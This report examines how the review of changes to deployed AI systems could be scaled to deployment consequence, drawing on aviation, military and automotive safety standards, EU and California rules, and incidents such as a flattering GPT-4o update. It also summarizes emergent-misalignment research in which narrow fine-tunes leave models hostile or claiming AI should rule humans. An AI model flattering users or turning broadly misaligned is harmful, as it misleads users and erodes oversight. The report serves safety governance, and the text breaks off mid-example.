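# Matching the Review of AI Behavior Changes to the Consequences of Deployment

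## What a behavior change is and how safety-critical software ties review to consequence

Companies that run AI models keep changing them after release. A chatbot or coding assistant may answer differently in April than it did in March because its developer trained it further, rewrote its instructions or modified the software around it. In this report, a "behavior change" is any alteration, anywhere in a deployed AI system, that makes the system respond or act differently. Developers make many of these changes, mostly to improve the system, and must decide how much to check each one before it reaches users.

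Since the 1980s, engineers who build aircraft software have graded it by the worst thing that could happen if it failed, and have required more evidence when the outcome would be worse.

### How a deployed model's behavior changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Further training changes the weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model and tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and the engineers adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer,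 and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behavior. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, often combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

Training a model is slow, but an edit to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it ahead of the user's messages, takes effect immediately. OpenAI changed both the prompt and the model in April 2025, after an update left GPT-4o flattering its users, validating their doubts and urging them toward impulsive actions. Staff rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began rolling back to the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

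The system prompt may also have contributed. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the prompts from before and after the fix. The earlier one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on. Willison also quoted an OpenAI employee who blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", whereas OpenAI mainly blamed the reward signals in a longer account a few days later. These explanations concern different layers of the product, and a user reading the chatbot's answers could not have told which was right.

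Some behavior changes involve no training. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company attributed the problem to three unrelated product changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model thought for a long time. Another change, on March 26, was meant to make the surrounding software clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. Willison (2026) singled out this change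 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The last of the three changes was a line added to the system prompt on April 16 to make answers less wordy. Together with other prompt edits, it hurt code quality, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. At first, neither the company's own use of the product nor its test suites reproduced the problems users were reporting. A review process that began only when someone retrained the model would have missed all three changes.

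Developers can also change which actions a model can take. Suppose a shop uses a model to draft refund emails, which a clerk reads and sends. If the shop then lets the model issue refunds directly, the weights and even the wording of the emails may stay the same, but a mistake can now pay out money. Such tools and permissions often affect the possible harm more than anything in the model does.

Reviewers should therefore assess the *configured system*, which is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. Model weights do nothing until somebody connects them to users or machinery. The developer that makes a model and the deployer that puts it into a product each control part of the configuration, and either can change the system's behavior without the other changing anything. A single edit can also affect many people. When OpenAI published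 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and one default personality for all of them.

### From failure condition to software level

The aviation standard is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the standard as one acceptable way to show that airborne software meets the rules. Regulators do not require manufacturers to use it, but a company that chooses to must follow it in full.

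Safety engineers start with the airplane's functions. For each one, they ask what would follow if it failed or misbehaved, and place the result in one of five classes of "failure condition". For many failures they can then work with probabilities. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the acceptable rate for a catastrophic failure condition at around one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. Software design errors do not fit this approach well, because they are present from the first day instead of appearing at a measurable rate as parts wear out. Nor can anyone find them all by testing every state of a complex, integrated system. The FAA therefore accepts disciplined development and checking in place of exhaustive testing, and requires more rigor where a malfunction could have more severe effects.

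The severity class fixes a software level, from A down to E, and the level fixes how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Software level | Objectives | Objectives met with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too strained to be reliable | B | 69 | 18 |
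| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; physical discomfort | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | E | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a statement, such as "High-level requirements comply with system requirements," that the developer must show to be true, with evidence on file. The developer has more freedom in how to show it. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructed the reasoning implicit in DO-178C, left out the standard's recommended activities almost entirely because a developer may propose alternatives to them.

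At Level D, the developer must mostly show that the software's requirements match what the aircraft needs, and that the finished program meets those requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. At Level C, the developer must also verify the detailed design and the source code, and show that the tests exercised every statement in the program. These additions account for most of the increase from 26 objectives to 62. Level B adds, among other things, proof that the tests also covered the program's decisions.

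Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but the number that require independence rises from 18 to 30. Independence means that someone other than the author verifies an item and that the team documents the separation. Two engineers at the same company can satisfy it. At Level B, for instance, someone other than the programmer must confirm that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Holloway and Graydon classed all the differences between A and B as matters of confidence, meaning that the extra effort for the most dangerous software goes into being surer of the same properties.

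DO-178C's requirements depend on the software's level, which a separate safety assessment assigns. Holloway and Graydon noted that software that belongs at Level A but receives Level D treatment is more likely to carry critical errors into service, while the opposite mistake wastes effort. They also recalled that the committee behind the standard had agreed on the need for nearly all the objectives but much less on why each belongs to a given level. Whether the stricter levels yield safer software is a separate empirical question. The FAA approves software only as part of a specific product, which is the aviation counterpart of reviewing an AI system as configured.

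### Data files that steer a program

In aircraft software, too, an engineer can change what the equipment does without changing the program, by replacing a *parameter data item*. This is a table or file of values that the program reads as it runs, such as the file that sets how an onboard operating system schedules processor time. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, regulators handled such files partly through project-specific review items before DO-178C. The new standard brought them under the same discipline as the code.

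A developer may verify the program and the file together. The developer can later change the file without verifying the program again only if they have already shown that the program handles every value within the limits set by the requirements and withstands files with an invalid structure. The new file still needs its own checks. *Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, describes two objectives for these checks. One applies from Level D upward and requires the file to contain everything the requirements define and nothing else, with each value correct and consistent with the others. The other applies at Levels A to C and requires evidence that verification covered every element, with independence at Levels A and B.

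A system prompt is clearly similar. Both sit outside the main program, are quick to edit, and can change what the system does while the program, or the set of weights, stays the same. An organization that followed the aviation rule would not approve a prompt edit without review just because the model was unchanged.

But a system prompt is harder to test than a parameter file. A parameter file has a defined structure and permitted ranges, so engineers can test the program across the whole range in advance. A system prompt is free text, so nobody can list all its permitted values. The instruction that damaged Claude Code's output did so in combination with other prompt edits, and testing that line alone might well miss the interaction. The reasoning-effort default from the same episode is much more like a parameter file, since it has a handful of possible values and a developer could test each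 one.

### Three bases for a review tier

A *review tier* is one of a small set of levels, each with its own required evidence, reviewers and approval. DO-178C's levels are tiers based on consequence, but an AI developer could sort changes by other criteria, and discussions of the subject easily confuse one criterion with another.

One basis for deciding how much review a change gets is its size, so a retrained model gets a heavier check than a reworded instruction. Size appeals largely because it is easy to see beforehand, but it can mislead. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that no launch is really small. A second basis is what the model can do, regardless of where people use it. OpenAI already checked, before releasing potentially frontier models, whether they could enable severe harm such as cyberattacks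 or the creation of bioweapons. Review levels based on capability are *capability tiers*.

The third is *deployment consequence*, the harm that could follow if the system failed in the setting where people use it, judged by severity, reach and reversibility. Aviation's five classes are one way to rate it, and military and automotive engineers have others. Suppose a developer adds the instruction "keep answers short" to two products built on one model, a recipe assistant and a tool that summarizes medication orders for nurses. The size of the edit and the model's capability are the same in both, but a shortened answer might leave out a serving suggestion in the recipe assistant and a warning about the dose in the nurses' tool.

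Aviation combines these bases. When a manufacturer modifies approved software, consequence still determines the level, which sets how strict the checking is. The FAA also expects a "change impact analysis" to establish how far the modification extends and what the manufacturer must verify again.

The question for AI is whether the rigor of review should follow deployment consequence in this way, or whether every behavior change should meet one standard. One argument for tiers is that expert attention is scarce. A single standard strict enough for the medication tool would delay trivial edits and urgent fixes, while one relaxed enough for trivial edits would let dangerous changes through. With tiers, a team also knows in advance what evidence it must provide. But someone has to choose the tier, often before anyone knows what the change will do, and a team with a deadline has a reason to choose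 a low one. Even small edits to a model can have wide and unintended effects. A general-purpose model built into many different products may have no single consequence to rate, and its developer may not know about the most dangerous use. The aviation comparison may also be weak, because DO-178C depends on sound requirements from outside the software team, and Holloway and Graydon cautioned that the standard alone would serve poorly in fields where developers write their own. A single standard would at least avoid the risk of assigning the wrong tier.

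## Deciding which changes need a fresh review

Developers change their AI systems too often to repeat every test each time. Somebody first has to decide which changes need a new review, whether the company holds all its reviews to one standard or sorts them into tiers. If nobody flags a change, it reaches users based on tests of an earlier version.

### What changelogs show

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, tried to measure how often updates matter. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes its analysis of 143 changelogs, the public notes in which developers list what they have changed. The notes came from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI and ran from October 2023 to January 2025. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and matched each type to the sources of "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. The term means large-scale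 harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

They judged that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, for instance by adding features, increasing a model's capabilities or making it available to more people. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. On average, the updated models scored 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than at first release, so a model can change a lot while keeping its name.

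The 61.1% is the share of updates that could add risk, whether or not anything went wrong. For example, the researchers thought that launching the Gemini app on iPhones should trigger a full assessment because it took the model to a new platform. It is also unclear what they counted, since neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143. The unit may have been the separate items within each changelog.

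Changelogs have their own gaps because they contain only what a developer knows about and chooses to publish. A changelog could have missed both the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not proactively announce, and the Claude Code bug, which Anthropic's engineers had not yet found. Changelogs also contain little information about where customers use a model, so a study of changelogs cannot rank updates by the harm a failure would cause.

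The Future Society proposed that updates which expand capabilities, add features or extend a model to new platforms should trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. It said minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools could get a simplified assessment or none, and that regulators should encourage safety updates. A developer can apply this scheme before release because it mostly depends on what the update is for. But an update's purpose doesn't reliably predict its side effects. OpenAI could easily have classed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users as a minor improvement. A safety update can also cause harm, for example by making a model refuse a nurse's legitimate question about an overdose. The Future Society acknowledged that it is difficult to define and measure changes well enough to keep large jumps in capability from escaping assessment.

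### Triggers in law and company policy

The law now limits some developers' choice about which changes to review. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

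Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, whether a change creates a new model with new legal duties depends on who makes the change. Anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run starts, even a large retraining, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep assessing the model's systemic risks throughout that lifecycle.

Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used in the original training. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

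Very few modifications come near this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so for the same model, a third of the computation means about a third of the data. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), another company would have to train on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning, which is further training on fewer, more specialized examples, might use 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, for a total of 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

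The European Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and presents this as support for innovation. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies can calculate the threshold, which is an advantage when deciding who must file paperwork, but it gives a reviewer almost no information about whether the model's behavior has changed.

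The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the more demanding triggers for the original developer. It is part of a code of practice that companies can sign as one way of complying with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model answers, a change in how people use the model or build it into products, and a serious incident or near miss. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

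Signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a date, a stage of development or wider user access. They must renew the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The report must include the system prompt, but editing the prompt does not by itself require a new report.

The Code ties review to consequences more closely than the compute threshold does, because a change in how a model is used can reopen the assessment even if the model stays the same. But it covers only systemic risks. The four that every signatory must consider are mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers. If an update made the nurses' medication tool described earlier leave out dose warnings, a report on those risks would probably still be valid.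 Medical-device regulators have separate rules for such a product.

One exception to the six-month rule applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause a systemic risk. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Only the benchmark comparison requires a measurement, and it measures capability. A model that became more willing to deceive but no more capable would pass the benchmarks, and the developer would notice the problem only by testing for deception separately.

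California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to qualify.

Many of these companies already had such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with published policies. Under the listed version of Anthropic's policy (2.2), the company would carry out a new comprehensive assessment once a model had become notably more capable in risky areas, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. The listed version of OpenAI's policy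 (2) also covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant the earlier safety reports no longer applied.

| Trigger | What it mainly measures | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third threshold | Size, as training compute | Almost any fine-tuning by another company, and all prompt edits |
| EU "similarly safe or safer" test | Capability | A shift in behavior that nobody has tested for |
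| EU Model Report update | Capability, tendencies, tools, use and incidents | Serious harm in one product that falls short of systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer counts as substantial | Anything below the developer's own line |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Capability and accumulated training | A move into a riskier use |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Capability and conditions of deployment | A change that the company expects to be too small to matter |

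Under these rules, whether a change needs review often depends on words such as "materially", "significant" and "substantially", and the company that wants to release the change is usually the first to apply them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) complains that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena wants a public classification of such choices, which would leave developers free to make them. Any such classification should include the decision that a change is too small for review, because that decision normally leaves no test results for a regulator to examine.

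### Small changes with wide effects

A review trigger based on the size of a change works only if small changes have small effects. Fine-tuning experiments are strong evidence against this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should rule over humans. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class. Checking only the number of examples, or only the code in them, would not have distinguished the two datasets.

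Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated ones. The effect has since appeared in models of different families and sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the effect occurs even with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on to a model's weights that engineers use for fine-tuning.

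In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it runs. Two methods of steering toward honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, but 24.2% and 20.8% of answers, respectively, were still misaligned. A reviewer who tested only honesty would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

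One possible explanation is that fine-tuning activates something the model already contains. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a narrow fine-tune left 27.7% of answers broadly misaligned. When the researchers repeated the training while blocking one small set of directions in the model's internal activity, no answers were misaligned. Blocking a random set of the same size left 27.5% misaligned. Adding the original pattern to the untouched model produced broad misalignment without any fine-tuning. If bad behavior is already available, a little training could be enough to bring it out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a few months later, still describes the cause as contested.

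The same fine-tuning can also produce far more misalignment on some test questions than on others, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning helped predict its answers afterward. A short test suite could therefore happen to contain only questions that the change didn't affect. A developer with access to the model's internals might be able to choose better ones.

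Reviewers also need to compare versions. Most safety benchmarks score a model at a single point, which mixes the effect of the latest change with problems the model already had. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures how much eight kinds of bad behavior change between the original model and the fine-tuned one. It pairs each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one, so researchers can separate the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

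The researchers chose the training data for these experiments because it was harmful, so the results do not show how often the effects of an ordinary update spread in this way. Most ordinary updates probably do not have effects that spread like this. But the results do show that a small training run is not evidence of a small change in behavior.

Older evidence comes from ordinary updates. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, by tairc, recounts how Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some results had improved and others had become worse. The newer models at first seemed to write less code that would run, but much of the problem was superficial formatting around the code, and they did better once the researchers corrected for it. Someone reading the answers on a screen would hardly have noticed the change in formatting,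 but it would have broken a product that ran the output directly.

### Reopening only the affected evidence

Another approach is to identify which parts of the existing evidence depended on what changed. *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) sets out a procedure for this, but it is so far only a specification. Srivastava, an independent researcher, lists seven hypotheses about whether it works and has tested none of them.

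Under R-BED, a team keeps a record of each piece of evidence behind its decision to deploy. The record describes the configured system that the team tested and gives a date for the next review. It also names the components on which the result depends, such as the model, the prompt or a permission, and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When somebody changes a component, they grade the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. The default result then follows from a table:

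| Size of the change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the team must rerun the test before relying on the evidence for any new decision, but an existing approval can stand until a set deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim it was meant to support. If an approval depended on evidence now marked "retest" or "invalid", whoever gave the approval must reconsider it.

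Srivastava uses the hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. The team claims that refunds above a set limit will not go through, whatever the model requests, and for a small pilot it will tolerate a failure rate of up to 10%. In the first test, none of 25 forced attempts succeeded, but with so few trials the true rate could still have been as high as 13.7%. The team then added an independent check on the company's server, and reviewers from outside the team made 60 more attempts. None succeeded, which lowered the upper bound on the failure rate to 6.0%, within the 10% tolerance, and supported the claim.

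Suppose the team makes a major change to the model. The evidence on refunds has a critical dependency on the model, so it becomes invalid, and the team has to repeat the attempts before it can make the claim again. The evidence that the agent cannot open other customers' accounts has a relevant dependency, so the team has to retest it. A monitoring drill has a peripheral dependency, so a person only has to confirm it. A test of how quickly staff detect a problem does not depend on the model and stays valid. A patch to the system prompt would not reopen any of these four records.

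These outcomes depend on how the team declares the dependencies. The server check is supposed to work regardless of what the model produces, so another team could reasonably call the dependency on the model peripheral, and then even a completely new model would lead only to a review. If a record declares no dependencies, any change bigger than a patch requires a retest. This safeguard doesn't apply when a team lists three dependencies but forgets a fourth.

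The fine-tuning experiments suggest that teams should note in these records that almost any evidence about how a model behaves depends critically on its weights, since a brief training run can have major effects. A careful team would therefore rerun most of its behavioral tests after any further training. R-BED would save it work mainly on evidence about server checks, permissions and other conventional software.

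Prompt edits are harder to place in the table because its rows still sort changes by size. The single prompt line that helped make Claude Code's work worse would probably have counted as a patch. If the team had marked the prompt as merely relevant to its coding tests, the result in the table would have been "no effect".

### When small changes add up

R-BED does not model what happens when many patches accumulate. Srivastava acknowledges this and advises each organization to set its own limit on cumulative change.

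Small increases in error can accumulate over many edits. Suppose an assistant wrongly approves 1% of insurance claims, and each edit to its prompt adds 0.3 percentage points. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will see almost no difference, but after 20 edits the error rate is 7%. Frequent changes also make it more likely that at least one will cause a serious fault. If each patch had an independent 1% chance of causing one, 100 patches would have a 63% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). According to The Future Society, the leading developers' models went through hundreds of updates in 2024, so 100 patches is a realistic number.

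Reviewers can catch drift by comparing each new version with the last one that passed a full review. Under the EU Code's version of this safeguard, a model can serve as the reference for the "similarly safe or safer" test only if it went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the Code was published. A developer therefore cannot build a series of slightly riskier models and compare each one only with the one before.

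This comparison does not help with a sudden fault in a patch that nobody tests. To catch that, a company needs to run full tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. R-BED's review dates, the Code's six-month reports and Anthropic's limit of six months' accumulated fine-tuning all work partly in this way, and none requires anyone to guess the effect of a single edit. Their weakness is that a fault can go unnoticed until the next scheduled test. In a recipe assistant, a fault might do little damage in six months, but in the nurses' medication tool it could harm a patient on the first day.

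## Assessing the consequences of a deployment

A team has to rate the harm a fault could do before deciding how closely to review a change, because that harm determines how soon somebody needs to find the fault. Since the rating describes a configured system, the team can prepare it before any particular update exists and reuse it until the users, the setting or the system's permissions change.

### From failure to harm

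Suppose a clinic gives its patients an AI assistant that asks about their symptoms and tells them how soon to seek care. A nurse reads each conversation afterward and calls anyone who may have received bad advice. The clinic would answer six questions to rate the consequences.

| Question | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| How could the system fail? | It leaves out a warning to seek urgent care, misreads a symptom, or sends healthy people to the hospital |
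| Who would suffer? | Mostly the patient, but also others waiting in a crowded emergency department |
| How severe is the harm? | At worst, death or permanent disability |
| How many people could it affect? | One per conversation, but the same fault could recur in every similar conversation |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often not, once treatment has come too late |
| What stands between the failure and the harm? | The nurse's check and the patient's own judgment |

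The list of failures should include some in which the system appears to have worked. In one of Srivastava's examples for R-BED, text in a retrieved note leads a refund agent to request an excessive refund while sending the customer a plausible reply. A team that considered only the wording of replies would not list this failure.

The team should assess severity, the number of people affected and reversibility separately, because a harm can be minor on one measure and serious on another. A leaked medical record might cause one patient moderate distress, but nobody can make it private again. The team should also rate severity as if the safeguards had failed. Otherwise, someone reading the rating cannot tell whether the outcome is mild or whether the team is counting on a safeguard, such as a nurse, to prevent it.

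### Severity and control in military software

American military programs follow the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), whose current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, the 2012 text drops probability, much as aviation does, and engineers combine severity with how much control the software has.

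The worst severity category, Catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could hospitalize at least three people, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal covers harm that makes someone miss at least a day of work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. Anything less is Negligible.

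Engineers then find the software's degree of control in the rows below. The number in each cell is the software criticality index, and software with an index of 1 requires the most work.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can step in to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
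| Redundant fault tolerant: needs a person or another system to complete its command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis, and index 3 also leaves out the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software belongs there.

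A program that skips the required work must record the gap as a risk, rated High for index 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The program manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Having a record of the skipped work is useful when a deadline is close.

The clinic's assistant could contribute to a death, so its severity is Catastrophic. It advises patients directly, so it is either autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on whether the nurse calls in time. Both classifications give index 1. If the assistant only wrote notes for a nurse who made every decision, the clinic could argue that it was influential. The index would then be 3, and nobody would have to analyze the design or code.

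The degree of control is useful to rate in AI systems because developers change it so often. Entropic Thoughts' *Military Standard on Software Control Levels* points out that language models have created new opportunities to use software in processes that people used to control. The standard's required tasks are harder to apply to AI systems, since nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads code.

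The categories also leave out reach, so one death and a hundred deaths are both Catastrophic. Assigning an index is only the first step, but Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, warned that programs often stop their analysis there and just label requirements as safety-related and test them. Whitford thought this supplied enough evidence for index 3 at best, even when the software belonged at 1 or 2.

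### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They consider how badly a failure could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (exposure), and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that engineers rank each factor, add the ranks, and convert the total into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The scales are roughly logarithmic, so adding the ranks approximates multiplying the underlying quantities.

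The highest ranks are 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability. A higher controllability rank means less chance of avoiding harm. If the three ranks add up to 10, the level is D, the strictest, and each point below that lowers the level by one, down to A at 7. Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a highway. The injuries could be fatal (3), most drivers use highways very often (4), and few could prevent a collision (3), so the fault gets level D. If trials showed that most drivers could avoid the collision, controllability would fall to 2 and the level to C. According to Krisper, a drop from D to C halves the development effort.

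The boundaries between ranks matter because so much money is at stake, and Krisper found those for exposure especially vague. Rank 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and rank 3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where a situation met six times a year belongs. Engineers can also measure exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time, and switching between these measures can change the rank completely.

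An AI team would face the same choice. A shop's AI assistant might receive a question about a dangerous drug interaction every week, which sounds frequent, even though such questions are a tiny share of its conversations. The problem is greater for a chatbot with a huge number of users, where something rare for each person may happen every day.

None of the three methods (the military software matrix, the automotive method, and aviation's failure conditions) uses the probability that the software will fail, so engineers can assign a rating before the software exists. An AI developer can likewise assign a rating before anyone knows what an update will do.

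### Two schemes for AI systems

In R-BED, a team keeps a register of possible consequences in twelve categories:

- physical safety, security, privacy and money
- law, discrimination, psychological harm, and dignity and autonomy
- continuity of operations, the environment, society and its institutions, and reputation

Each entry describes how the harm could happen, who would suffer it, and its severity, reach, duration and reversibility. It also states whether the organization prohibits the harm or, if not, how much of it the organization will tolerate.

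An entry is "high-consequence" if its severity is high or severe, or if the harm is irreversible. In Srivastava's refund example, an unauthorized refund is not high-consequence because the harm is moderate and partly reversible. Showing one customer another customer's account is also a moderate harm, but it is high-consequence because nobody can take the information back. Safeguards do not affect the label. High-consequence entries must meet stricter rules, such as having evidence that does not come only from the team that built or operates the system.

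Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe a second scheme in *EnterpriseVal*. They tried out parts of their evaluation system at a global bank. They rate autonomy from A0, for a system that only answers questions, to A4, for one that acts within set bounds and has its work reviewed afterward. They rate consequence on four levels: C1 for internal and reversible effects, C2 for output that informs someone's judgment, C3 for output that alters records or decisions, and C4 for regulatory, customer or financial harm. A team averages the two numbers and rounds up to get an evaluation intensity from 1 to 4.

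At intensity 1, people grade the accuracy of at least 100 units of output, such as sentences. Intensity 2 adds repeated runs, checks that the graders agree, and decisions based on the cautious end of each confidence interval. Intensity 3 adds a measure of whether the system succeeds on every one of several attempts, logs of each step, and limits on cost. Intensity 4 adds adversarial tests, independent validation, and monitoring in production.

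One of the bank's systems drafted credit memos, which analysts then edited. It was A1 and C3, so its intensity was the average, 2. A system for assessing internal controls was A2 and C3, which averages 2.5 and rounds up to 3. Ali and colleagues intended the formula to prevent a team from under-testing a high-consequence assistant on the grounds that it "only drafts".

The average can still let low autonomy offset a severe consequence. A system that only answers questions, in a setting where errors could badly harm customers, is rated A0 and C4 and gets intensity 2. An agent that acts on its own, in a setting with only internal, reversible effects, is rated A4 and C1 and gets intensity 3. The military matrix reverses this order. Influential software in a Catastrophic setting gets index 3, while autonomous software in a Negligible one gets index 4, which is less demanding. The military order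 seems better for deciding how much review a change needs, since an agent's independence matters little if anyone can easily undo what it does.

### One update in three deployments

Categories are useful for setting a tier in advance. Once a team has some measurements, it can also estimate how much harm to expect. R-BED uses an identity from earlier work by Srivastava and Sah:

**expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm**

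The loss per use is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that get past the safeguards and by the average harm those failures cause. Multiplying this by the number of uses per day gives the daily loss. The three factors in the loss per use each require different evidence. A team can estimate the failure rate by testing the system on realistic cases. To estimate the share of failures that get past the safeguards, it has to cause failures deliberately and count how many get through. To estimate the harm, it needs evidence about what happens to the people affected.

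Suppose a developer makes a model's replies shorter, and the change affects three products built on the model. In each product, the change causes an additional 1% of replies to leave out something important. These numbers are invented.

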